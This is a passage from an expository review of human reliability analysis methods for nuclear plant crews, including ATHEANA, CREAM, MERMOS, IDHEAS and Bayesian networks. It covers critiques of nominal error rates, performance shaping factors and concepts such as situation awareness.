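Critics often treat four separate claims as one. They say that a nominal rate is the rate in a context somebody chose, that the effects of different conditions do not separate into independent multipliers, that nobody can list the important contexts in advance, and that people change the context as they act. None of these claims rules out every error probability, and only the first shows that a particular kind of probability does not exist.

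That claim follows from the arithmetic of the first-generation methods. Every multiplier is 1 in ordinary conditions, so the nominal rate is the failure rate in those conditions, and somebody had to decide what counts as ordinary. The claim rules out only context-free probabilities. In the example, 0.001 is the rate in the ordinary context and 0.006 is the average over both contexts, and neither is a property of the task alone. Confusing the two rates can give a "probability" above 1. Crews are 500 times more likely to fail in the rare context than in the ordinary one, so an analyst who takes 0.006 from a plant's records, treats it as the nominal rate and multiplies it by 500 gets 3.

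Defenders of quantification can accept all this, because anyone who calls a nominal rate conditional concedes that conditional rates exist. A relay's failure rate also applies only to some range of temperature and load, and engineers do not conclude that relays have no failure rate. Many designers of later HRA methods accepted that error rates depend on context. Moura, Beer and colleagues note in *Human error analysis* that ATHEANA and CREAM put less weight on "a hypothetical inherent human error probability".

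Dougherty also defends the base rate, remarking that the reliability of an action "may only be partially dependent" on its context. If so, a base rate with modest adjustments will be close enough for many tasks. He gives a plausible example. After a reactor shuts down, operators in the plant he studied begin with a procedure for checking that the safety equipment is working. They know it by heart and practise it in almost every simulator session. He calls this procedure "essentially contextless" and is content to use standard methods for it. His remark that "context is everything" was about decisions like the one at Davis-Besse, where context plausibly matters much more than it does for a memorized check. However, Dougherty relied on judgement and did not measure the effect of context on either kind of task.

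The claim about multipliers is an objection to one way of estimating conditional failure rates. Suppose that a poor display raises the failure rate from 0.001 to 0.01, and that lack of time does the same. An analyst who multiplies the two effects will predict a rate of 0.1 when both are present. If crews in that situation actually fail half the time, no pair of multipliers fits all four rates. But 0.5 is still a valid conditional failure rate, and the analyst could look it up if someone had measured it. With eight factors, as in SPAR-H, and only three levels for each, there are 6,561 combinations, which is too many to measure, so analysts multiply instead.

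The claim that nobody can list the important contexts in advance is more serious, because the formula needs a complete list. Dougherty thought analysts could predict outside influences on a crew, such as alarms and interruptions, but could predict what the crew knows only "somewhat", how it would think hardly at all, and its emotions apparently never. Even an outside influence can be something no analyst would have listed. At the Rancho Seco plant in California in 1978, a technician dropped a light bulb behind an instrument panel, which cut the power to several of the instruments. A false alarm then shut off the main water supply to the steam generators.

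According to Dougherty, the operators at Rancho Seco nevertheless responded without error, using a reading from the plant computer. He speculates that people become alert and improvise when they can see that they have lost their instruments, but may keep believing something false when the fault is subtler. Whatever the reason, people do not necessarily fail in a context that nobody foresaw.

An analyst can therefore put a range on what the missing contexts might contribute. Suppose the listed contexts cover 99 per cent of occasions, with a failure rate of 0.001, and nothing is known about the rest. The overall probability is then between 0.001, if crews never fail in the unlisted contexts, and 0.011, if they always do. A factor of eleven is wide, but a PRA can use such a range. The claim does undermine the practice of estimating, especially when the estimate is very low. An analyst who gives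 an HEP of 0.00001 implies that unlisted contexts in which crews would almost certainly fail arise on fewer than one occasion in 100,000. Some analysts have been wary of such figures. Dougherty mentions that Wreathall, who estimated failure from the time available, set a floor of about 0.00001 because his curve kept falling as the time increased.

Dougherty also gives a reason not to worry too much about unusual contexts. Woods had criticized HRA for concentrating on textbook accidents with a single fault. Dougherty answers that Woods is right about how crews perform but may be wrong about risk, since a rare accident combined with a failed instrument is rarer still. That combination is rarer, but it adds little risk only if its rarity more than offsets the higher failure rate. In the two-context example, the rare context occurs about a hundred times less often than the ordinary one but has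 a failure rate 500 times higher, so it causes about five times as many failures. Dougherty's answer is safe only when the probability of the context is lower than the nominal failure rate. If crews ordinarily fail once in a thousand times, a context that occurs once in a million times cannot add much to the total, even if every crew fails in it.

A more radical critic might say that every serious accident is unique, so it makes no sense to ask how often its context occurs. An HEP for that accident could then not be a long-run frequency, but it could still be a degree of belief, which is how many risk analysts treat probabilities of rare events. An analyst who uses degrees of belief, however, cannot claim that observation alone determines the HEP.

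Three events illustrate the last claim, that people change the context as they act. When the Cali crew accepted the new runway, the first officer said that they would "have to scramble to get down". An analyst would normally score lack of time as an outside condition affecting the crew, but the crew's own decision had created some of the time pressure. At Davis-Besse, the operator who pressed the wrong buttons isolated the steam generators, which helped create the situation in which his colleagues had to decide about feed and bleed. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut off the emergency water. More than an hour later, steam in the system was making the main coolant pumps vibrate, and the operators shut those down as well.

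These cases make it misleading to score the context once at the start of a task and keep the score fixed, but they do not rule out a probability for the outcome. An analyst can model the task as a sequence in which the context affects each action and each action changes the context for the next. Dougherty sketched such a model for feed and bleed, with seven branching points, four of them crew decisions. He proposed to run it many times on a computer and count how often the core melted, but he did not have the probabilities or times it needed. Like the claims about multipliers and unlisted contexts, the claim that context changes during a task shows that estimation is harder, not that there is nothing to estimate.

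People also change the context between accidents, though more slowly. Dougherty reports that operators in simulators had once been reluctant to use feed and bleed, but that this reluctance seemed to disappear as the industry trained them to accept it. An HEP based on the earlier crews would have been out of date within a few years, even if it had been exactly right when made.

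## What do lists of performance factors leave out?

Suppose a crew has poor procedures and little time. An analyst using a first-generation method multiplies a nominal rate of 0.001 by 5 for the procedures and by 10 for the time, which gives an HEP of 0.05. The plant's managers ask how much rewriting the procedures would help. The analyst resets that multiplier to 1 and tells them the HEP would fall to 0.01.

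This is right if the two conditions are unrelated, perhaps because the time limit depends only on how fast the reactor heats up. But the crew may be short of time because poor procedures make the operators lose ten minutes looking for the right page. Better procedures would then solve both problems, and the HEP would fall to 0.001. The list gives 0.01 in both cases because it records only that both conditions were present, not whether one caused the other.

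The original figure of 0.05 is correct either way, so an analyst who only wants the plant's current risk can ignore how the factors are connected. The connections matter when someone uses the list to choose an improvement. A plain list is least reliable for that purpose, which is awkward for moderate critics such as French and colleagues, who value HRA as a way to improve designs.

Ignoring the connection can also distort the multipliers. If poor procedures always cause a shortage of time, plant records will show crews with poor procedures failing 50 times as often as other crews. An analyst who uses that 50 as the multiplier for procedures, and then multiplies by 10 for time, counts the shortage of time twice and gets an HEP of 0.5.

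An experienced analyst would probably notice the connection and rescore the time as well. But a less experienced analyst may not, and a reviewer who sees only the scores can't check that reasoning. In a 2015 review of the criticisms of HRA, Baziuk, Nuñez McLeod and Calvo found that no first-generation method explains how its factors affect performance, and that most HRA theories assume the factors are independent. Later methods did not fully solve this. In *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, Ekanem (2013) still listed the lack of an explicit causal model among the field's most notable problems.

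### Shared causes, combinations and timing

Two factors may also have a common cause. An understaffed plant, for example, has tired operators who are short of time. Suppose that fatigue and lack of time each occur on one occasion in ten, and that each multiplies an HEP of 0.001 by 10. If they occur independently, the average HEP over all occasions is about 0.0036. If they always occur together, it is about 0.011, three times as high, although each is as common as before and has the same multiplier.

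Other factors do little harm until they coincide. A crew with a faulty gauge can usually discover the fault by checking a second gauge, and a crew with only one gauge can manage as long as that gauge works. Suppose each condition alone doubles a failure rate of 0.001. Multiplying the two effects, as the list does, gives 0.004 for a crew with both. But a crew whose only gauge is faulty has nothing to compare it with, and its true failure rate could be 0.3, 75 times the prediction.

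A single score for each factor also leaves out timing and feedback. A phone call that takes up ten of the crew's 30 minutes may do little harm at the start, when operators are waiting for readings to settle, but a great deal at minute 20, when they are about to start the pump. Feedback makes such delays worse, because a hurried operator who makes a slip spends time correcting it and then has to hurry even more. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh make a similar criticism of how analysts adjust for dependence between successive actions in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*. They consider accidents such as a station blackout, the loss of a plant's AC power, in which stress and workload build up as the operators work through a series of recovery actions. Multipliers applied after the base HEP do not capture this build-up.

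### Labels that rename the outcome

All these examples treat a factor as separate from the failure. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that some popular explanations of accidents do not separate the two. They called these explanations folk models, a term from the philosopher Stephen Stich, and described three faults. A folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking the first down into parts that researchers can measure. No evidence can prove it wrong, and people easily extend it to situations it was never meant for.

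Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to relax and stop checking equipment that runs automatically. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, a page on an aviation safety site, lists definitions from the literature, including "overconfidence", "self-satisfaction" and "low index of suspicion". None of these explains how an operator comes to miss a warning. The page also explains why complacency is hard to disprove. Pilots are complacent only if they check an instrument less often than is optimal, and the optimal rate is very difficult to define. Missing a signal does not prove complacency, because a pilot can check an instrument often enough and still fail to recognize what it shows.

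Critics say the same about "loss of situation awareness", which roughly means no longer knowing what is going on around you. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker repeats John Flach's argument that this label and "complacency" are used in a circle. A crew is said to have lost awareness because they were complacent, and the lost awareness is then taken as evidence of their complacency. Dekker defines the loss as "the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now". He reports that 85 per cent of the accident reports from an Australian safety bureau in 1996 mentioned it, and that prosecutors had used it to accuse an operator of criminal negligence.

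If Dekker is right about how people use the label "loss of awareness", it is useless for calculating an HEP. If investigators apply it only to crews that failed, the failure rate "given loss of awareness" will always be 100 per cent. The criticism applies much less to factors that an analyst can rate before anything happens, such as the minutes available or whether a written procedure exists. Workload and stress are somewhere in between, and Baziuk and colleagues note that HRA classifications often use such terms without defining them precisely.

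In one of several replies to critics of these concepts, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are supported by a large body of experiments. They said that all three are distinct from performance and falsifiable, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. In one common test of situation awareness, the experimenter freezes a simulation, hides the displays and asks the operator what is happening. The score comes before the outcome, so it can't simply be a restatement of the outcome.

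Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, say that this reply "thoroughly debunked" the folk-model critique. They cite a meta-analysis by Endsley of 243 studies, in which 89 per cent of the studies using objective measures found that situation awareness predicted performance. The average correlation was 0.46, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in performance. Endsley also developed one of the leading models of situation awareness, so she has a stake in the result. Another meta-analysis, by Bakdash and colleagues, found that measures of situation awareness did not correlate well with performance. Endsley and Sasangohar object that it did not account for which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. Their objection is fair if researchers specify these links before they see the results, but choosing them afterwards makes the concept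 as hard to disprove as Dekker and Hollnagel said it was.

Still, researchers can test whether situation awareness predicts performance, which is why the two sides can disagree about the size of the correlation. The charge that the concept is unfalsifiable therefore fails for situation awareness as experimenters measure it, but it remains convincing for many accident investigations. Nobody freezes a real flight to ask the pilots what they know, and an investigator who infers their awareness from the crash repeats the circular reasoning Flach described.

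The reply on complacency is less complete. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency as the result of the person, the situation and the automation interacting, with attention in the central role. Their model at least tries to break the label down, but Dekker still cites it as an example of the circle because it links complacency to a loss of situation awareness.

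Carsten and Vanderhaegen's (2015) editorial *Situation awareness*, which introduces a journal debate on the concept, describes two further replies. Endsley denied that using the concept means blaming the operator, and Patrick Millot wanted to improve the concept rather than discard it. In the same debate, Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Broken components versus broken systems*, accepted most of Dekker's criticism but argued that systems, not individuals, lose situation awareness.

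Salmon and his co-authors use the example of a 2007 collision at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, in which a truck hit a passenger train and killed 11 people on board. Official investigators found that neither the warning devices nor the road and rail infrastructure had played a causal role, and that the driver had not responded in time "for reasons not determined". Prosecutors charged him, and a jury acquitted him. Salmon and his co-authors point out that he had driven the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train at the crossing. Physical features hid the approaching train. Information about earlier near misses had not reached the people who could have acted on it, and a risk assessment tool had rated the crossing too low to get full barriers soon.

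This account explains much more about the collision than "the driver lost awareness" does, and more than a list with scores for visibility and expectation would. But the explanation comes from the near misses, the rating tool and the driver's seven years of experience. Salmon and colleagues respond directly to Flach's circle by saying that the system lost awareness, because awareness is "an emergent property of sociotechnical systems". This is another label, so Dekker and Hollnagel could make the same complaint about it.

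### From factors to mechanisms

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead tried to describe mental processes in more detail. Its *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, published in 2016, reviews thousands of papers and reports on how people perceive, decide and act. It divides an operating crew's work into five functions: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and working as a team.

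For each function, the team listed the immediate causes of failure, the mental mechanisms behind them and the factors that affect those mechanisms. One immediate cause of a failure to notice is that the operator does not perceive a cue. For example, an alarm light might look like its neighbours (a factor) and fail to attract the operator's attention (a mechanism), so the operator does not see it (the immediate cause). An analyst who knows this chain can tell that a brighter light might help but another hour of training on the procedure probably won't.

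The report directly answers the objection that factor lists don't explain how a condition leads to a failure. It also makes some use of the ideas that Dekker attacks. It discusses several models of situation awareness, including Endsley's, but treats awareness as the result of operators making sense of a situation. However, the team inferred many of the causal links from the literature. It also concentrated on trained crews following procedures at a reactor running at power, so the links may not hold for other kinds of work.

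The NRC used the review to develop a new method, IDHEAS. *Capturing cognitive causal paths in human reliability analysis with Bayesian network models* (Zwirglmaier, Straub and Groth, 2017) describes the version then under development. That version has 14 "crew failure modes", such as "critical data misperceived". For that mode, the analyst decides whether the control-room interface is good or poor, the workload high or low, and the training adequate or not, by answering two to five questions about each. The questions partly provide the decomposition that Dekker and Hollnagel wanted. The answers determine which branch of a tree the analyst follows, and experts have chosen the probability at the end of each branch.

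The tree solves the problem of the two gauges, because each combination of conditions has its own probability and nobody has to multiply. But it can't show that one factor causes another, so the problem of procedures and time remains. Zwirglmaier and colleagues also criticize the IDHEAS developers for not making clear why they left some mechanisms and factors out of the trees. Ekanem's Phoenix method has 19 failure modes and uses a network of factors, but the version they describe has no arrows between factors either.

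### Building a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. To build one, the analyst chooses the variables and their possible states, such as "good" or "poor", and draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable's table gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it.

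For the crew with poor procedures, the network needs three variables, and the probability of any combination of their states is

P(procedures) × P(time | procedures) × P(failure | procedures and time),

where the vertical bar means "given". With the multipliers from the example, the table for failure is:

| Procedures | Time | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Enough | 0.001 |
| Poor | Enough | 0.005 |
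| Good | Short | 0.01 |
| Poor | Short | 0.05 |

The middle term describes how available time depends on procedures, which the list left out. If time is always short, whatever the procedures, improving them from poor to good moves the crew from the last row to the third, and the HEP falls to 0.01. If time is short only when procedures are poor, the same improvement moves the crew to the first row, and the HEP falls to 0.001. If crews with good procedures are still short of time on one occasion in five, the HEP falls to 0.0028. If crews with both problems actually fail 30 per cent of the time, the analyst can put 0.3 in the last row.

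Networks also reduce the number of probabilities that somebody has to supply. Zwirglmaier and colleagues give an example with four factors and one failure event, each with two states. A complete description of how the five vary together needs 31 separate probabilities. Their network needs only 14 because it assumes that most of the variables do not affect each other directly, and the saving is justified only if that assumption is correct.

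Katrina Groth helped introduce this approach to HRA. In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth (2009) built three models of how the factors relate and proposed them as a replacement for linear HEP calculations. Groth and Mosleh (2011) continued this work in *Development and Use of a Bayesian Network to Estimate Human Error Probability*. But *Use of Limited Data to Construct Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Groth and Swiler, 2013) includes a 2013 paper, reprinted as an appendix, that counted more than 50 HRA methods. It reported that neither the NRC nor practitioners in the American nuclear industry had adopted any of the ones based on Bayesian networks.

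Groth and Swiler therefore converted a method that practitioners already used. They took their network's structure from SPAR-H and its probabilities from SPAR-H and expert estimates, and later updated the probabilities with simulator data from the Halden project. An analyst can use such a network even when some conditions are unknown, because it also contains probabilities for the conditions. But a network does not correct the numbers it starts with. If the analyst fills in the failure table by multiplying SPAR-H's factors, the failure probability for the crew with the single faulty gauge will still be 0.004.

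More recent networks also include the mechanisms. Levine, Al-Douri and Groth (2024) traced direct and indirect paths from factors through mechanisms to crew failure modes in information gathering. Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, applied causal networks to a flood outside the plant, a situation that conventional HRA does not cover well.

Feedback remains difficult to model because the arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop. To represent hurry causing slips and slips causing more hurry, an analyst needs separate variables for each stage of the accident, each with its own probability table.

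### What the experts still decide

Experts usually supply the initial probabilities, and researchers then update them with data. Zwirglmaier and colleagues explain how this works for a single failure rate. The expert gives a best estimate and a degree of confidence, which together amount to an imaginary set of trials. An expert who says 0.1 without much confidence might be treated as having seen 2 failures in 20 trials. Researchers add the real failures and trials to the imaginary ones. After 4 failures in 25 real trials, the estimate is (2 + 4) / (20 + 25), or about 0.13.

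The result depends heavily on the expert's confidence. If the same estimate of 0.1 is given the weight of 50 failures in 500 imaginary trials, the same data raise it only to 0.103, although crews in the real trials failed 16 per cent of the time. The data have even less influence on estimates for rare failures. Twenty-five trials will probably contain no failures whether the true rate is 0.001 or 0.01, so they can do little to show which expert was right. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, still list scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

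Updating the probabilities also does not change the arrows the experts drew. Groth and Swiler tried to learn the structure from data, but their algorithms could not find a structure for some of the variables. They identified nine sources of data on human performance and got access to six, but the sources recorded different variables and were hard to combine.

Even plentiful records might not show which way an arrow should point. Suppose that poor procedures and lack of time usually occur together. Poor procedures might waste the crew's time, or the plant's worst procedures might be the ones for fast-moving accidents, in which time is short anyway. Networks with the arrow in either direction can fit the same records equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what better procedures would do, which is what the managers asked. Researchers could find out by rewriting a procedure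 and comparing how long crews take with the old and new versions in the same simulated accident.

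## What do the critics put in place of a nominal error rate?

Critics of the nominal rate wanted analysts to look harder for the accidents in which crews do badly, and several groups built methods for doing so. The choice of accident matters when comparing an old procedure with a new one in a simulator, because crews may do well with either if every gauge works and the plant behaves as it did in training. These methods differ in how much of the old calculation they keep. ATHEANA keeps the human error probability (HEP) but changes how analysts arrive at it. Hollnagel and a colleague kept a failure rate but tried to take human error out of it, and Hollnagel's later work doesn't use a probability.

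### How ATHEANA finds a difficult context

ATHEANA stands for "A Technique for Human Event Analysis". Its developers studied serious events at nuclear plants and concluded that well-trained operators usually make serious errors only when the situation is unusual, hard to understand or otherwise conducive to error. They called such a situation an error-forcing context, a combination of system state and working conditions that makes failure likely. The main guideline is the NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000). *ATHEANA User's Guide* (Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, 2007) later described how to apply the procedure.

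A team of operators, trainers and risk analysts first agrees on the question to answer and the accidents to cover (Steps 1 and 2). In Step 3 the team writes out the base case, the accident as everyone expects it to go, with the pressures, alarms and procedure steps in order. In Step 4 it breaks the human failure event into unsafe acts, the particular things a crew might do or omit. For instance, feed and bleed could fail because the crew starts it too late, controls the flow badly or stops it too soon.

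Step 5 is a search for weak points in what the operators know, including informal rules that usually work, such as "protect the pumps". In some accidents, a crew that follows this rule might shut off a pump that the core needs.

Most of the effort goes into Step 6, the search for deviations from the base case. Forester, Bley and colleagues, in *A Description of the Revised ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis)*, divide it into four searches:

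- The team applies words such as "larger", "smaller", "faster" and "slower" to the accident and considers how each change would look from the control room.
- It goes through the decision points in the procedures to see where a deviation could lead the crew to the wrong action.
- It looks for equipment faults that depend on failures in a support system.
- It uses tables of other possible causes to look for anything the first three searches missed.

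In each search, the team looks for a mismatch, such as a plant that behaves differently from the one the operators trained on. The NRC's user guide suggests ordinary candidates, such as a key gauge that is out of service for calibration, an air compressor that fails by chance and sets off a distracting alarm, or an unusually slow and methodical crew on shift.

The search was less orderly at first. Peer reviewers in 1998 liked the idea but complained that the instructions had too many places where "and then a miracle has to occur", so the developers revised the searches. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the regulator independently, reviewed the new version in *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines* (1999). The committee welcomed the shift of attention from "human error" to context but feared that the work involved would discourage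 analysts from trying the method. It wanted a quick way to decide which human actions justified using the method.

### Where the probabilities come from

Once the team has identified the contexts, it applies the total-probability formula to the accident, multiplying the probability of each context by the probability of the unsafe act in that context and adding the results. If there are several unsafe acts, it also adds their contributions. The sum includes the nominal context, in which nothing unusual happens, so the old HEP is still one of the terms.

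An example in the user guide shows what the other terms can add. It assumes that a plant loses its main feedwater once in ten years and that the auxiliary supply then fails one time in 10,000. If crews fail to start feed and bleed with a probability of 0.005, the whole sequence happens about once in 20 million years. The example then also assumes that distracting alarms accompany half of these accidents, that a quarter of crews are very methodical, and that such a crew fails 30 per cent of the time when there are distracting alarms. This combination occurs in one accident in eight and adds more than seven times the risk of the original estimate. If the nominal rate applies in the other accidents, the overall HEP is about 0.042 instead of 0.005.

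The authors made these numbers up, so the example shows only that an overlooked context could matter this much. They admit that the benefit depends on analysts finding contexts that are both dangerous and reasonably common.

An analyst can estimate how often distracting alarms occur from plant records and equipment failure rates. The 30 per cent figure is much harder to support. The developers at first suggested HEART as one source for such figures, which would have brought the nominal rates for generic tasks back into the calculation. The Advisory Committee pointed out that HEART was years older than ATHEANA and that nobody had adapted it to the new method. It judged the search for contexts well advanced but said the quantitative part still needed "significant development".

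The developers then turned to expert judgement. Jain (2004), in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees*, sent the regulator's advisers the developers' paper on the new approach. A facilitator describes the context to a group of trainers, operators and risk analysts, who discuss how the conditions work together and check a list of about 50 other influences. Each of them then draws a probability distribution alone. They start with the worst case, such as the weakest crew in the middle of the night, then consider the best case, and fill in the range between last. As a guide, "likely to fail" means about 5 crews in 10, and "extremely unlikely" about 1 in 1,000. The group then compares and defends the curves until they agree on one.

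The developers did not start from a nominal rate because the nominal context may be a best case rather than the usual one. Analysts normally assume that the only broken equipment is the equipment named in the accident sequence, but a plant has thousands of components, and several are probably out of order at any moment. The developers also argued that in a strongly confusing situation, the crew no longer has a well-defined task to which a nominal rate could apply, and deciding what to do becomes the hard part.

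This is a good argument against extrapolating from a nominal rate, but it doesn't show that experts can do better. The developers themselves cite research in which people were 98 per cent sure of their ranges, but the true value fell outside them about half the time. They tried the approach in three plant studies and reported that the experts gave fairly consistent estimates and easily reached agreement. That is encouraging about the procedure but weak evidence of accuracy, since people who have just discussed the same information can easily agree on a wrong number.

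### Too much context or too little

Dougherty, who had called for a second generation of methods in 1990, evaluated an early version of ATHEANA in 1997. In *Human errors of commission revisited* he liked much about the search but objected to the term "error-forcing". He argued that if the situation really forces the action, the crew has no chance of success and it makes no sense to call the action an error. The Advisory Committee also objected to the term, but because the guideline allowed for "error-forcing" contexts so mild that they did not make failure any more likely.

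Dougherty mainly criticized the developers' worked example, in which a small leak drains coolant from the reactor, faulty instruments show plenty of water and pressure, and the crew turns off the emergency injection and leaves it off. He recalculated the last step.

| Step | ATHEANA example | Dougherty |
|---|---|---|
| Small leak, per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Water-level reading fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
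| Pressure gauges stick high | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Crew stops injection and never restarts it | 0.15 | 0.00025 |
| Core damage, per year | 0.000015 | 0.000000025 |

The two results differ by a factor of 600. According to Dougherty, the developers justified their 0.15 only by saying that the accident might happen between two and six in the morning. He says they ignored everything that would help the crew over the following hours, including rising pressure in the containment building, procedures rewritten after Three Mile Island to catch this error, and a support centre staffed by people who had not been there when the error was made.

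He supported this with the example of a leak at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska in July 1992. The pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, and two backup gauges were out of sight on a back panel. The crew, following its procedure, turned off two of the three injection pumps. The shift's technical adviser discovered that the gauges disagreed, but the senior operator did not normally work with him and believed the panel operator instead. The mistake was harmless. Dougherty went through the plant's procedures and found several later points where they would have led the crew to restart the pumps if the situation had worsened.

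Fort Calhoun shows how a context can mislead a crew and still leave it many chances to recover, but it does not establish Dougherty's figure. Dougherty, one of the strongest advocates of context, had gone back to a base rate and multipliers. He started from a basic error probability of 0.032, multiplied it by 6 for the early hour and by 0.5 for the technical adviser, and then multiplied by 0.14 three times for the support centre and the later warnings. He considered his factors conservative, but if the support centre had believed the same faulty gauge, the last three would have been far too low.

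Still, Dougherty was right that HRA must account for "all of its context". Analysts will overestimate risk if they search only for conditions that cause failure, and underestimate it if they assume ideal conditions. The 2000 guideline does include a list of cues to help analysts estimate whether a crew would notice and correct an error.

Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, found an example in that guideline with the opposite problem. The analysts estimated how likely a crew was to reduce or shut off the cooling water to the steam generators after losing the main supply. They counted a single error-forcing context, in which the crew was worried about overcooling and several level gauges had failed. This context had a probability of one in ten million and a failure rate of 0.5, so the probability of the error came out at one in 20 million.

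Reer points out that this means crews would almost never make the error in the other 99.99999 per cent of cases. But operators at two plants, Trojan and Davis-Besse, had degraded this cooling while the gauges were available. Reer still called ATHEANA a milestone. Analysts can avoid this mistake by including the nominal context in the sum, as the later user guide requires. But they then need a good estimate for the nominal context too, and the probabilities for specific contexts remained the weak point in all five newer methods that Reer examined.

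### A failure rate without human error

Hollnagel's CREAM, published in 1998, begins with nine "common performance conditions", including the available time, the number of simultaneous goals and the quality of the procedures. In the basic version, the analyst rates each condition and uses the ratings to place the crew in one of four "control modes". Each mode has a range of failure probabilities, which runs from 5 in a million to 1 in 100 for the best mode, "strategic", and is above 1 in 10 for the worst, "scrambled".

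An extended version for more detailed work uses something much like a nominal error rate. The analyst picks one of 13 types of cognitive failure, looks up its basic probability and multiplies it by factors for the conditions. Hollnagel took the basic probabilities from existing sources, including THERP. Reer notes that "faulty diagnosis" has a basic value of 0.2 and "decision error" only 0.01, with little explanation of why one should be 20 times more likely than the other. In theory the combined multiplier can reach 4,000, which would raise even the lowest basic value, 0.0005, to 2, although a probability can't exceed 1.

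In *Failures without errors*, Fujita and Hollnagel (2004) argued that "human error" is ill defined and that accidents result more often from working conditions than from people, so it makes little sense to build a risk assessment out of individual errors. They therefore modified the basic version of CREAM so that the analyst could calculate a mean failure rate directly from ratings of the working conditions, without deciding who might err or how.

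An analyst can check whether any calculation of this kind still contains a nominal rate by entering neutral ratings for every condition. If the result is 0.002, for example, that is a nominal rate, even if it isn't called one. If poor procedures then raise the result to 0.01, they have a multiplier of 5. That multiplier may change with other conditions, which would make the calculation better than a plain list of factors, but it would still start from a nominal rate.

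HEART and SPAR-H start from a value that depends on the type of task, whereas Fujita and Hollnagel make the failure rate depend only on the working conditions. This implies that, under the same conditions, an operator is as likely to misdiagnose the whole accident as to press the wrong button. That follows naturally from Hollnagel's view that analysts should measure the variability of the context, but it seems unlikely to be true, except perhaps as a rough average over everything a crew has to do.

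Their proposal answers the objection about blame better than it answers the others. No operator appears in the calculation, so nobody can read the result as a measure of how careless operators are. But someone still has to define failure, and risk analysts could already do that without judging anybody's conduct. The ratings are also still a list, with the usual problems of lists. Later researchers seem to have treated the work as an ordinary improvement to the old calculation. *A new hybrid approach to human error probability quantification* mentions it among several attempts to improve CREAM and the estimation of HEPs.

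### A sensible strategy in the wrong situation

The French electricity company EDF developed a different method, MERMOS, in the late 1990s. Analysts start from a "mission", such as keeping the safety injection running for the first hour of a leak, and construct as many stories as they can in which the crew fails at it. In one of Reer's examples, the crew believes the reactor has enough water and sees the pressure in the containment building rising sharply. The safety engineer is absent or agrees with everyone else. The crew decides to limit the release of coolant by switching off the pumps. Each decision makes sense given what the crew believes, so MERMOS in effect applies Dekker's local rationality principle to predicting failures.

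The analyst gives each element of a story a probability between 0.01 and 1, multiplies these to get the story's probability, and adds up the probabilities of all the stories. Multiplying makes small disagreements grow quickly. If one analyst gives each of a story's six elements a probability of 0.3 and another gives each 0.2, their results differ by a factor of 11. EDF's analysts also add a residual probability, between 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 10,000, for failures that nobody has imagined. They were right to include one, because no team can think of everything. But they based its value on EDF's previous method, and Reer could not find a fully documented application of MERMOS to check.

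### Can anyone tell the new numbers from the old?

In 1993, before any of these methods was finished, Dougherty predicted that context-based and factor-based methods might be indistinguishable once analysts put numbers on them, because there were too few data to support anything more elaborate. He expected the two approaches to merge eventually.

He was largely right about the failure rates within each context. CREAM took its values from first-generation methods, ATHEANA's developers suggested HEART before they settled on expert judgement, and the residual in MERMOS came from an older French method. Reer's review allows a more direct check on MDTA, a method for analysing misdiagnosis. In its main example, the probability that a crew mistakes a small leak for a different accident is 0.0064. Without the ordinary operator errors, whose probabilities come from expert judgement and apparently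 from THERP, it would be 0.00027, so about 96 per cent of the result depends on the old kind of error probability.

But the methods differ in how they describe the contexts. Analysts in Japan used ATHEANA to study three ways in which a crew might wrongly shut off cooling after a tube ruptured in a steam generator. They assumed a failure rate of 0.5 in all three error-forcing contexts, but the resulting probabilities ranged from about 8 in a million to 44 in 1,000, entirely because some combinations of gauge failures are much more common than others. This is a very clear example of Hollnagel's point that the context provides the signal, although the analysts produced it partly by assuming the same 0.5 each time.

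One of the three Japanese results also has a rough counterpart in a British study that used HEART. Both concern a crew that ends feed and bleed too early. The British analysts started from a nominal rate of 0.003, adjusted it for unfamiliarity and conflicting objectives, and arrived at 0.02. The Japanese analysts multiplied the probability of a faulty level gauge, 0.088, by 0.5 and got 0.044. The results differ by a factor of about two, which is small by the standards of HRA, and the plants and accidents were not the same. A reader couldn't tell from the numbers alone which method had produced which, but the British analysis gives a plant manager a reason to improve training, while the Japanese one gives a reason to fix the gauge.

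The NRC's current work does not settle the matter in the critics' favour. The decision trees in its version of IDHEAS for reactors running at power have no single base rate for analysts to adjust, but a later version, IDHEAS-ECA, brings base probabilities back. The analyst chooses one for each kind of mental failure based on how familiar the accident is, how good the information is and how complex the task is, then raises it for other conditions such as stress or poor procedures.

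These base probabilities already depend on three aspects of the context, so they are not context-free in the way Hollnagel objected to. The NRC also changed how the other conditions combine. Suppose the base is 0.01 and two conditions would, on their own, multiply it by 3 and by 5. The older methods multiply the factors, which gives 0.01 × 3 × 5 = 0.15. IDHEAS-ECA adds the increases, which gives 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 0.07. The NRC's analysts now describe the context first and then adjust a base rate, so Dougherty's merger has more or less happened. Testing how well any of these methods predicts what crews do requires experiments.

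### Looking at ordinary work instead

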